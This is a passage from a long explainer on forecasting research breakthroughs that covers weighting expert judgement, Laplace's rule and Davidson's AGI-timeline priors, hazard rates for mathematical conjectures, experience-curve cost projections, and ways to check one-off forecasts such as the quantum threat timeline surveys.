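p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

and the analyst averages it over the questions. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst can measure the shares on a logarithmic scale.) The true value plays no part in the score beyond helping to set the range, so a reckless expert can do well on information alone.

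An expert's weight is their accuracy score multiplied by their information score. If David scores 0.014 for accuracy and 1.6 for information, because his ranges are narrower, his weight is 0.014 × 1.6 = 0.02. If Clara scores 0.83 and 0.8, her weight is 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.66, about thirty times as much. Accuracy affects the weight more because it usually differs between the best and worst members of a panel by a factor of ten thousand or more, while information varies much less. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

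Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. This ensures that an expert maximises her expected weight in the long run by stating the percentiles she believes, whereas without a cut-off she might gain weight by stating others. This reasoning doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries different levels and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of accuracy and information on the seed questions. The chosen level often excludes good experts too, when the remaining experts already cover what they know.

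### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) draws on 49 studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Only 140 of the experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics, so giving some experts more weight than others could improve the combined estimates considerably.

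A fair test has to use questions that did not set the weights. Cooke and colleagues therefore calculated the weights from about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which a study with ten questions has 45. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, as measured by the product of accuracy and information. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in five million. Performance weights typically scored 1.63 times as high as equal weights. The ratio was 2.0 in studies where one expert received all the weight and 1.4 in the others.

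Performance weighting did better only because it produced narrower ranges. Its average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, and a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. This result is of little use to an agency that mainly wants to avoid surprises, but much more useful to one that finds equal-weighted ranges too wide to act on.

The statisticians Wilson and Farrow used the older studies to question whether high scores reflect skill or luck, although they also found that equal weighting did worse. In reply, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panels would have looked like the shuffled ones, but they differed at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion.

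That makes pure luck very unlikely. But Cooke devised the method he is testing, and in a study with ten seed questions, each test rests on only two of them. The shuffling also shows only that some experts do better than others across one set of seed questions. It doesn't show whether those experts also give better odds for breakthroughs.

Even without seed questions, organisers can avoid the common mistake of averaging experts' percentiles instead of their distributions. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found that forecasts made by averaging percentiles fell below the 0.05 accuracy threshold in 28 of the 49 studies. Averaged distributions fell below it in two studies when experts were weighted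 equally and in three when they were weighted by performance.

Averaging experts' median estimates can also produce a less accurate best guess than averaging their full probability distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

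### From ranges to yes/no breakthroughs

The classical model needs experts to give ranges, but the answer to a breakthrough question is usually a single probability. A yes/no outcome reveals little about how well the expert judged the odds. Suppose an expert gives 10% to each of ten independent events whose true chance is 20%. More than a third of the time, at most one of them will happen and her record will look fine, whereas ten ranges were enough to show that David's estimates were unreliable.

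Hanea and colleagues report that yes/no forecasts need far more seed questions than ranges do, and that organisers often leave seed questions out to save the experts work. They also note that all the evidence for performance weights comes from ranges. Instead, they tried weighting people by signs of good judgement, such as giving several reasons, changing their minds after discussion or doing well on a quiz about research methods. They concluded that the extra work of collecting this information was hard to justify. Weights based on the width of people's ranges did somewhat better, though not conclusively.

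If the breakthrough is a threshold on something measurable, the agency can still use the classical model. It asks each chemist for a range for the lowest cost of organic cells by 2035, rather than the odds that the cost will reach four cents. It then weights and combines the ranges and calculates the probability of four cents or less. This works less well when the target is ambitious. If four cents is below every chemist's 5th percentile, the answer depends heavily on how the analyst extends the curve below the lowest number any chemist gave. For a breakthrough with no natural scale, such as whether a proof exists, there may be no range to ask for.

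### Keeping the answers apart

Cooke notes that Morgan and others argue against combining experts' distributions unless policy requires it. Their case is strongest when the experts hold different theories. Suppose the panel member who said 1% believes that sunlight inevitably breaks the bonds in any organic cell, and the one who said 50% believes that a better seal will prevent the damage. The average of 20% is a fair summary if each theory is equally likely to be right, but nobody on the panel believes it. It also looks the same as 20% from three people who agree. In that case there may be little left to do but decide whether to fund the programme, whereas here a cheap test of sealed cells could move the odds most of the way to 1% or 50% before the agency commits its budget.

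Averaging the experts' answers for each hurdle and then multiplying the averages repeats the mistake of treating dependent hurdles as independent, because one theory can make an expert optimistic or pessimistic about every hurdle at once. It is better to calculate an overall probability from each expert's own answers and combine only those totals, if at all.

Sometimes the agency doesn't need a combined figure. If success were worth $2 billion instead of $100 million, the $15 million programme would be worth funding at any odds above 0.75%, and even the most sceptical member of the panel puts the odds of success at 1%.

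## What can experts use when there is no base rate?

The organic solar cell is a solar technology, a new material and a research project with a deadline, and there are past cases of all three. Bistline's claim that breakthroughs are unique is true only of their details, since nobody has built this particular cell before.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) treat any technology as one draw from a common pool. They gathered cost and production data on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. They then fitted simple trend lines to earlier costs and tested how well those lines predicted later costs. The errors grew with time in a similar way across the pool, which let the researchers attach a typical error to a forecast for any one technology. For example, they expected electricity from home solar panels to cost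 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a typical error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

For breakthroughs, though, the pool has a serious gap because it leaves out technologies that never reached the market. Each of the 62 needed at least ten years of price and production figures to qualify, and a cell that fell apart in sunlight would have had none. The agency could use the pool to judge how fast a working cell might get cheaper, but not whether the cell will work.

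Even with good records, the agency has to decide which past cases count, which is known as the reference-class problem. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* estimates that plant costs rose by 20% with each doubling of the world's geothermal capacity, but that American plant costs fell by 18% with each doubling of national capacity. A planned American plant belongs to both classes. The American class resembles it more closely but contains fewer plants, and the data give only 70% confidence that American costs fell at all. Industry interviews gave reasons to take the American figure seriously, including uniform geology and know-how from oil drilling, so choosing the class also required expert judgement.

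### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose the agency ignores other technologies and considers only that people have tried and failed to reach the target. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far.

Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and assume that at the outset every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

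∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next m trials fail, given that the first n did. It is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(n + m + 1).

After n failed trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next one. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). If chemists have pursued an organic-cell target for 20 years without success and have nine years left, counting each year as a trial gives a 9/30, or 30%, chance that they will reach it.

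But a trial doesn't have to be a year. Say the field has used 300 researcher-years and $100 million so far, and expects to use another 300 researcher-years and, because pilot factories are expensive, $300 million by the end of 2035.

| What counts as one trial | Trials so far | Trials to come | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 20 | 9 | 30% |
| A researcher-year | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| $1 million | 100 | 300 | 75% |
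| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 573 | 70 | 11% |

The odds are higher in the second and third rows because effort is growing, which means that much of it is still to come. The last row counts from the first researcher-year, which assumes that researchers learn more from early work than from later work. Under that assumption, going from 300 to 303 researcher-years counts for no more than going from 100 to 101. Laplace's rule gives no reason to choose one row over another.

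Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, ran into the same difficulty when he applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI began, researchers had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, so the rule gave them a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of succeeding by the end of 2036. Depending on the unit, the answer ranged from 14% to 71%. Starting the count in 1800 lowered it to 7%, and starting in 2000 raised it to 43%.

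### Choosing a better starting point

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule was that its initial estimates are far too optimistic. Before any work has begun, the rule gives a project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure is 99%. Anyone who knows that ambitious research usually takes a long time would start with a much lower estimate.

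He therefore let the user choose the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. If it is 1/N, the simplest version of his method works like Laplace's rule with N − 2 imaginary failures added to the record. The chance of success in the next m trials becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's answer again. Davidson called the results semi-informative priors, because they use some general knowledge about research but nothing specific about how close the goal is.

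| First-trial probability, per year | AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | Organic cells by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 30% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 7% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The user can also set how quickly failure lowers the odds. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, a hundred years of failure could reduce it to 1/1,100, 1/200 or 1/110, depending on this setting. Davidson found the first drop too large and the last too small. Within the range he considered reasonable, the setting changed his forecast by less than two percentage points, far less than the first-trial probability did.

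Davidson compared four reference classes to choose a first-trial probability for AGI. The first was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, but the list left out failures. He got a probability of 1/50 from an optimistic reading of the list and 1/300 from a cautious one. The second class was technologies that transformed work and society, which are so rare that the probability had to be below 1/130. The third was technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. For these, a probability above 1/100 would have implied an implausible number of transformative inventions per decade. The fourth class, mathematical conjectures, had the best data and gave about 1/170, but Davidson considered it the least relevant to AGI. He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called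 all four arguments fairly weak.

In March 2021 Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. The estimate combined versions that counted years, researcher-years and computing power, and put some weight on AGI being impossible. It is best read as what effort and failure alone suggested at the time, because Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving. In the version that counts years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year was 1 in 364 at the end of 2020. Six more years without AGI would lower it to 1 in 370, regardless of what AI systems had learned to do by then.

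A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains the method, calls the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, as long as the method spreads belief sensibly over the total effort the goal might need. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which gave much lower odds in the early years but came within a factor of two of his main model after a few decades. This answers part of the objection, though the choice of 1/300 still rests on judgement.

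The formula also works in reverse. The engineer's 15% for organic cells corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/32, which implies an even chance of success within the first 31 years of work. A facilitator can ask her whether she would have accepted those odds when the work began. If not, she should be able to name something chemists have learned since then that justifies the higher odds.

### Hazard rates for mathematical conjectures

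A hazard rate is the chance that a problem still open today will be solved in the next year. Mathematics is a good field for measuring hazard rates because historians can often date both a conjecture and its proof.

Estimating how long conjectures take to prove from solved ones alone would make the wait look too short. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. Four of them, named after Burnside, Heawood, Adams and Weil, took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years to prove, an average of about 43. Such a list leaves out conjectures that are still open, however long ago they were posed.

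Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. For each age, the group compared the number of conjectures solved at that age with the number still open, so an unsolved conjecture counted for as long as it had existed. The results fitted a half-life of 117 years, which gives an open conjecture about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, or roughly 6% in any given decade. Unlike the odds from Laplace's rule, these stay the same however long a conjecture has been open.

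The list has opposing biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes waits look shorter. They may also remember conjectures because they were hard, which makes waits look longer.

A deeper problem with counting in years is that much less mathematical work was done in a year in 1800 than in a year in 2000. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not rule out a constant rate of 1% a year in their data. They still concluded that the data did not support a meaningful forecast, largely because the number of mathematicians had grown roughly exponentially.

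AI has since changed who does the work and how much gets done. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. In the 20 months to the end of August 2025, 111 problems on the site moved from open to solved, some because people found or verified older proofs. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that AI tools had helped resolve about 100 by February 2026, at first by finding existing results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture had been open since 1946, and a hazard rate calculated in 2020 would have implied a 0.6% chance of it being resolved in 2026, the same as in any other year.

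The change also affects the mathematicians who used to solve Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen, has stopped trying because AI now solves them.

One remedy is to count attempts instead of years. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that one Google DeepMind system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, or 9%. These rates include the failures, which most announcements leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They chose a fixed list of 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. In August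 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none.

A rate per attempt doesn't stay accurate for long either, because it applies only to one system and one set of problems. A database described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* showed AI attempts succeeding 1% to 2% of the time in January 2026, mostly on easier problems. As the easy problems are solved, the remaining ones get harder on average, but newer models also get better, and we can't tell from past rates which effect will be larger. An agency would have the same problem if an automated laboratory began testing thousands of solar materials a week, because twenty years of failure by hand would be a poor guide to the next nine years.

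### Asking about features instead of the future

Experts may be able to describe a technology better than they can predict it. *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization* (Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen, 2023) uses this idea to estimate the future cost of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Their method relies on the experience rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time the total amount ever installed doubles. If the rate is r, a technology that costs C₀ today will cost

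C₀ × (1 − r)ᵈ

after d doublings. Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose electricity from organic cells costs 16 cents and the target is 4. At an experience rate of 20%, the industry has to grow its total installed capacity about 74-fold. At 10%, it has to grow about 9,000-fold.

A new technology has no experience rate of its own. Earlier studies of carbon-removal machines had borrowed one from other low-carbon technologies, a choice Sievert and colleagues criticised as arbitrary. They instead divided each machine into components and interviewed experts about each one's complexity and need for customisation. They gave each component a range of experience rates based on mature technologies with similar features. A simple part that a factory can make in thousands gets cheaper faster than one that engineers must redesign for every site. A computer repeatedly drew a rate for each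 component and added up the costs, which produced a probability distribution for the cost of the whole machine.

The full study, *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024), estimated that one design would cost $341 per tonne of carbon dioxide removed (90% range $226 to $544) once the industry could remove a billion tonnes a year. The central estimates for two other designs were $374 and $371. An agency that defined a breakthrough as $100 per tonne at that scale would conclude that all three were unlikely to achieve one. Sievert and colleagues had already suggested this in 2023.

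*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* also checks the method against the known costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. The projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the check covers only three technologies, all of which reached commercial use. Wide ranges also overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones, and anyone who rates solar panels today already knows how cheap they became.

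Experts' ratings can conflict with their direct forecasts. The International Energy Agency asked experts about geothermal costs and projected falls of up to 80% by 2035. In the geothermal study, 11 experts instead rated the technologies from 1 to 6, which the researchers converted to a scale from 1 to 3. A new approach that fractures hot rock scored 2.5 for complexity, compared with 2.0 for conventional plants. It scored 2.4 for customisation, about the same as conventional plants. Ratings like these suggest slow progress worldwide, so the researchers doubt the 80% figure. The outcome isn't known yet, but models based on experience curves have been more accurate than experts' direct forecasts of energy costs in the past.

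The method applies only once a technology works, so it can't help estimate whether a cell will survive in sunlight or whether a conjecture has a proof. In the earlier breakdown of the organic-cell programme into four hurdles, it could inform the estimate for the last one, the 60% chance that printed panels reach the cost target, if someone also forecasts how many panels the industry will install.

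### When to start from an outside estimate

An outside estimate, which is based on past cases instead of the details of the project, is a good starting point when the record includes failures, people still do the work in much the same way, and several reasonable reference classes give similar answers. Suppose those classes give organic cells about a 5% chance of success. The engineer can then work out how strong her own evidence has to be to justify a higher estimate. If a promising test result is four times as common in programmes that later succeed as in those that fail, it raises the chance from 5% to about 17%. Her estimate of 15% would be reasonable if she had such a result, but hard to defend on enthusiasm alone.

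A gap between experts' forecasts and the historical record can also be informative when the experts are more pessimistic. Bistline's turbine specialists expected efficiency to improve more slowly than it had in the past. They may have seen technical limits that a trend line wouldn't reflect or overlooked new designs, and the facilitator should find out which.

An outside estimate misleads when research methods have changed, as they have in mathematics, or when direct evidence is much stronger than the evidence from similar projects. If every organic solar cell fails within a week in sunlight and nobody knows why, a 5% success rate among other solar programmes overstates the near-term odds. Davidson says his own method gave near-term odds for AGI that were too high because it ignored how far the AI systems of the time were from AGI.

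When Laplace's rule gives answers from 11% to 75%, as it did here, the agency has no single outside estimate to start from. Picking one figure would hide the disagreement, and putting it in the evidence file could anchor the panel. It is safer to let the experts answer privately first, then show them the full range with the assumptions behind each figure, and ask for reasons before they answer again. The IDEA protocol already has two private rounds, so this would add only one item to the discussion between rounds.

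## How can an estimate for a one-off event be checked?

A single outcome is weak evidence about which of two estimates was better. Suppose the agency's panel gives organic cells a 10% chance of reaching their target by 2035 and a rival panel gives them 40%. If the cells succeed, that outcome was four times as likely under the rival's estimate (0.40 ÷ 0.10), so someone who trusted the two figures equally beforehand should now put 80% on the rival's and 20% on the agency's. If the cells fail, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 in favour of the agency's estimate (0.90 ÷ 0.60), and an even split moves only to 60-40. Most attempts at a breakthrough fail, so the agency will usually get the less informative result.

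### How many outcomes it takes

A longer record helps, but it has to be quite long. Say the agency collects all the events to which its panel gave 10%, and wants to know whether such events really happen 10% of the time or 20%. By the usual standard in statistics, it accepts a 5% risk of condemning a good panel and wants an 80% chance of catching a bad one. The number of forecasts it needs is about

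[(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice the agency could take 70 forecasts and reject the panel if 12 or more of the events happen. A good panel would fail this test by bad luck about 4% of the time, and a panel whose events happen 20% of the time would fail it about 77% of the time. If five such forecasts resolve each year, the agency will have its answer in 14 years.

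The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but outcomes within a field seldom are. Ten solar projects that all need the same sealant, for example, tend to succeed or fail together. When forecasts come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of just 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the agency needs about 130 forecasts. Asking more experts the same questions doesn't help, because each question still has only one outcome.

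Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, points out that someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. An average Brier score would not show the difference, so the agency should also count how often the events in each group happened.

### Test questions and milestones

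Seed questions provide outcomes without the wait, but experts are usually asked only about ten. If an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles are right, an average of 0.5 of the ten true values should fall below her range and 0.5 above it. By a common rule of thumb, each interval should have at least five expected values, which would take 100 questions. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, and defends the number as a compromise that spares them work. His test also treats the answers as independent, so a chemist could score very badly if one wrong idea about how sunlight damages cells made her miss several questions.

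Even a high score on questions about today's cells doesn't show that a chemist can tell whether somebody will find a better material.

Milestones are closer to the real question because they are intermediate results of the research itself, but they are hard to define. This problem arose in the Global Risk Institute's yearly survey of quantum computing experts. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are prone to errors, so engineers hope to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2021* asked when somebody would demonstrate a logical qubit in a design suitable for scaling up. Of the 44 experts who answered, 31 saw about an even chance or better of this happening within three years.

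Quantum computing experts turned out to be forecasting different things, so nobody can score their forecasts fairly. One expert wanted errors rare enough for a thousand logical qubits to run a thousand steps, while another thought logical qubits already existed in embryonic form. Some objected that a claim of scalability means little until somebody has scaled the design up. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* instead let each expert name a milestone, which avoided the argument but produced dates for dozens of different events.

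A well-defined milestone may still be weak evidence about the final goal. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people about early signs that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters how much each result would change their own estimates. A question scored well if it had a reasonable chance of changing those estimates a lot. The best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best of the popular AI questions taken from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters, but they suggest that most milestones people discuss are nearly useless as checks on a distant forecast.

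For the same reason, the agency should pick milestones on which its experts disagree. If the most optimistic and the most sceptical chemist both give 80% odds that a laboratory cell will reach the required efficiency, the result can't show which of them to believe. A test of whether the cell survives in sunlight might, if their odds for it differ. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest a follow-up from 2030, as their questions begin to resolve, to see whether forecasters change their estimates in the way they said they would. If an expert said a failed test would halve her odds but doesn't change them when it fails, that may be a reason to doubt her original estimate.

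### Consistency and agreement

Some mistakes show up without any outcome at all. Suppose the engineer puts organic cells at 15% overall. In a separate session, she gives a planned sunlight test a 50% chance of success, and says the cells would have a 40% chance of reaching the target if they pass and 5% if they don't. Together these answers imply

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225,

or about 23%, so at least one of them is wrong. She might decide that the test has only a 29% chance of success, which brings the total back to 15%. Tests of this kind can expose a careless estimate cheaply, and the facilitator should run them before anyone goes home. Passing them, as with de Finetti's bets, is only weak evidence of knowledge.

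Agreement between separate panels seems more reassuring, though it can be overstated. In a 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, experts expected a quantum computer able to break current encryption in 2033 on average, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *RAND on Quantum Computing Quantum Computers to Arrive by 2033*. In the Global Risk Institute's 2021 survey, 28 of 46 experts put the chance of one by 2036 at about even or better. The two panels agree less closely than these figures suggest, because some of RAND's experts answered "never", which can't be averaged with dates.

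The two groups also drew on much the same information. One respondent to the 2021 survey said the estimate was based partly on the published plans of Google and IBM, which anyone in the field could read. If those plans were too optimistic, both panels could be wrong in the same direction. Comparing the surveys with a different method would be a harder test, and *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that expert surveys still disagree with models that start from the hardware.

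### Scoring experts against each other

In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and earns a better score the closer she gets. The groups can't talk to each other. If she knows only that the others are well informed and trying hard, her best guess at their answer is the answer the evidence supports. The organisers can calculate her score within days, even for an event that may never happen.

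Reciprocal scoring can reward people for withholding what they know. A chemist who has seen unpublished test results might put the odds for organic cells at 40% but expect the other group to say 10%. If her penalty is the squared gap between her estimate and theirs, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 40% and none for reporting 10%. She then has a reason to hide her view, even though an agency looking for breakthroughs would want to know about those test results. The method therefore suits questions where the evidence is public, though even then it can't detect an error that both groups share.

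Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published early results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI specialists and others. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each as closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

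But a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance that everybody picks it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks a rapid majority is impossible and the second gives it a 23% chance. The Institute's data were correct, but its report misinterpreted them. After criticism from readers, including the blogger titotal, the Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

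### The drift test

If an organisation asks the same question every year, it can also check how the answers change. A person's estimate for a fixed date should already reflect everything she expects to learn. The engineer who says 15% would raise her estimate to 40% if the sunlight test succeeds and lower it to 5% if it fails, and the average of those two figures, weighted by their chances, is 15%. Her estimate may change a lot by next year, but she shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average, because if she expects to say 25% next year, she has reason to say 25% now.

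An estimate can decline slowly and still follow this rule. If the 15% chance is spread evenly over nine years, a year without success should lower the estimate to about 13.5%. The small chance of success that year, which would have raised the estimate to 100%, balances this drop.

The yearly quantum survey is a good place to try the test. Since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have asked experts the same question about how likely it is that somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours. Such a machine would break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. Mosca and Piani (2024) disclose in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* that their company sells protection against this threat, which gives it an interest in high estimates.

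The experts choose from seven answers, and the middle one, "about 50%", covers 30% to 70%. The reports therefore give two averages, a low one calculated from the bottom of each expert's chosen range and a high one from the top.

Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the latest edition, puts the chance within ten years at 28% to 49%, up from 19% to 34% the year before. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), an analysis of that edition on a specialist website, calls it the highest ten-year estimate in the series. Part of the rise comes from a later deadline, because "within ten years" meant 2034 in the 2024 survey and 2035 in the next. To compare the surveys at the same date, the last column below gives each one's estimated odds for 2035, found by drawing a straight line between its ten-year and fifteen-year averages.

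| Survey | Experts answering | Within ten years | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46 | 17% (low average only) | 34% (low average only) |
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 23–44% |
| 2023 | 37 | 17–31% | 23–40% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 23–40% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 28–49% |

The odds for 2035 fell sharply, stayed level for three surveys and then rose. They show no steady trend that an observer could have exploited, so the averages pass the drift test, at least over this short run. Mosca and Piani take the similar figures from one survey to the next as a sign that experts see steady progress.

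The latest rise may be smaller than it looks. The 2025 edition came out in March 2026, so its respondents may have been thinking of 2036. If they were, the matching figure from the 2024 survey is 27% to 46%, and the odds have hardly risen. The panel has also shrunk to 26 people. Six of them moving from "unlikely" to "about 50%" would account for the whole change in the odds for 2035, and so could a few sceptics dropping out.

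In May 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney published a way to break RSA-2048 with fewer than a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. Experts who hadn't expected this were right to raise their odds. In the 2021 survey, Bill Coish had written that more than 10 million physical qubits would almost certainly be necessary, so he had reason to raise his. Dave Bacon had written that he suspected breakthroughs within ten years would make the task less demanding than people believed, so his odds should already have allowed for some of the improvement. Without these written reasons, nobody could tell whether an expert who raised their odds was responding to news or making an overdue correction.

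PostQuantum describes a newer design that needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, under aggressive assumptions. If designs that need fewer qubits keep appearing and experts raise their odds after each one, their estimates will start to drift predictably.

### Drift that an average can hide

In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, one respondent says they have given roughly the same odds every year since 2019, and that they intentionally pushed the timeline back this way. This would make sense if the chance of success were the same every year, as in the constant rate that AI Impacts fitted to mathematical conjectures. But most experts in these surveys see almost no chance of success in the first few years and a much better chance later.

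Take someone who says 1% within five years, 20% within ten and 50% within fifteen. After five years without success, the same beliefs imply

(0.20 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.01) ≈ 19%

for the next five years, and about 49% for the next ten. If she repeats 1% and 20% instead, she has cut her odds severely, and only bad news could justify that. If she planned from the start to repeat them, her first answers were too high by her own lights.

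Another anonymous respondent wrote in 2021, and again in 2022, that within 20 years somebody would either have built the machine or found out what prevents it. Nearly the same passage appears in the 2024 report with "20–25 years", so the deadline moved from 2041 to at least 2044 in three years.

The 21 people who answered every survey from 2019 to 2021 show a similar pattern. The ten-year odds they gave fell from one survey to the next, even though each new deadline was a year later. Among all respondents, the ten-year odds rose, because newcomers' answers hid the regulars' growing doubts about the near term. An organisation that wants to use the drift test should therefore keep the same people on its panel and publish their results separately.

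Even a panel whose estimates don't drift may be wrong, since an expert can ignore all evidence and say 15% every year. Outcomes remain the only direct check. The five-year forecasts from 2021 have expired, and nobody has announced a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048. Of the 46 experts, 25 had put the chance below 1% and one had put it at about 50%. The 25 had therefore given this outcome a probability above 99%, compared with about 50% from the one, so the result favours their estimates by roughly two to one.

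## How accurate have forecasts of technologies and research projects been?

Researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes for energy costs, clinical trials, repeated experiments, industrial projects and grants. Few of the outcomes were breakthroughs, and most came within ten years. Still, these records are the best available guide to how far an agency can trust the engineer's 15% estimate for organic solar cells. Experts have tended to expect too little of energy technologies and too much of their own projects.

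### Energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what simple trend models would have predicted from earlier years' data. Some models tied the fall in cost to cumulative production (Wright's law), and others tied it to time (Moore's law).

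The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC. The models' ranges, which were meant to contain the actual cost 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. But both methods underestimated progress, and their central forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies.

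Six technologies are a small sample, and the six errors aren't independent, because government support and growing markets pushed down the costs of several technologies at once. In CMCC's summary, the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. A trend model also needs a history of costs, which organic cells don't have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* adds that experts' direct cost estimates were especially poor for new technologies, for which an agency has little other evidence.

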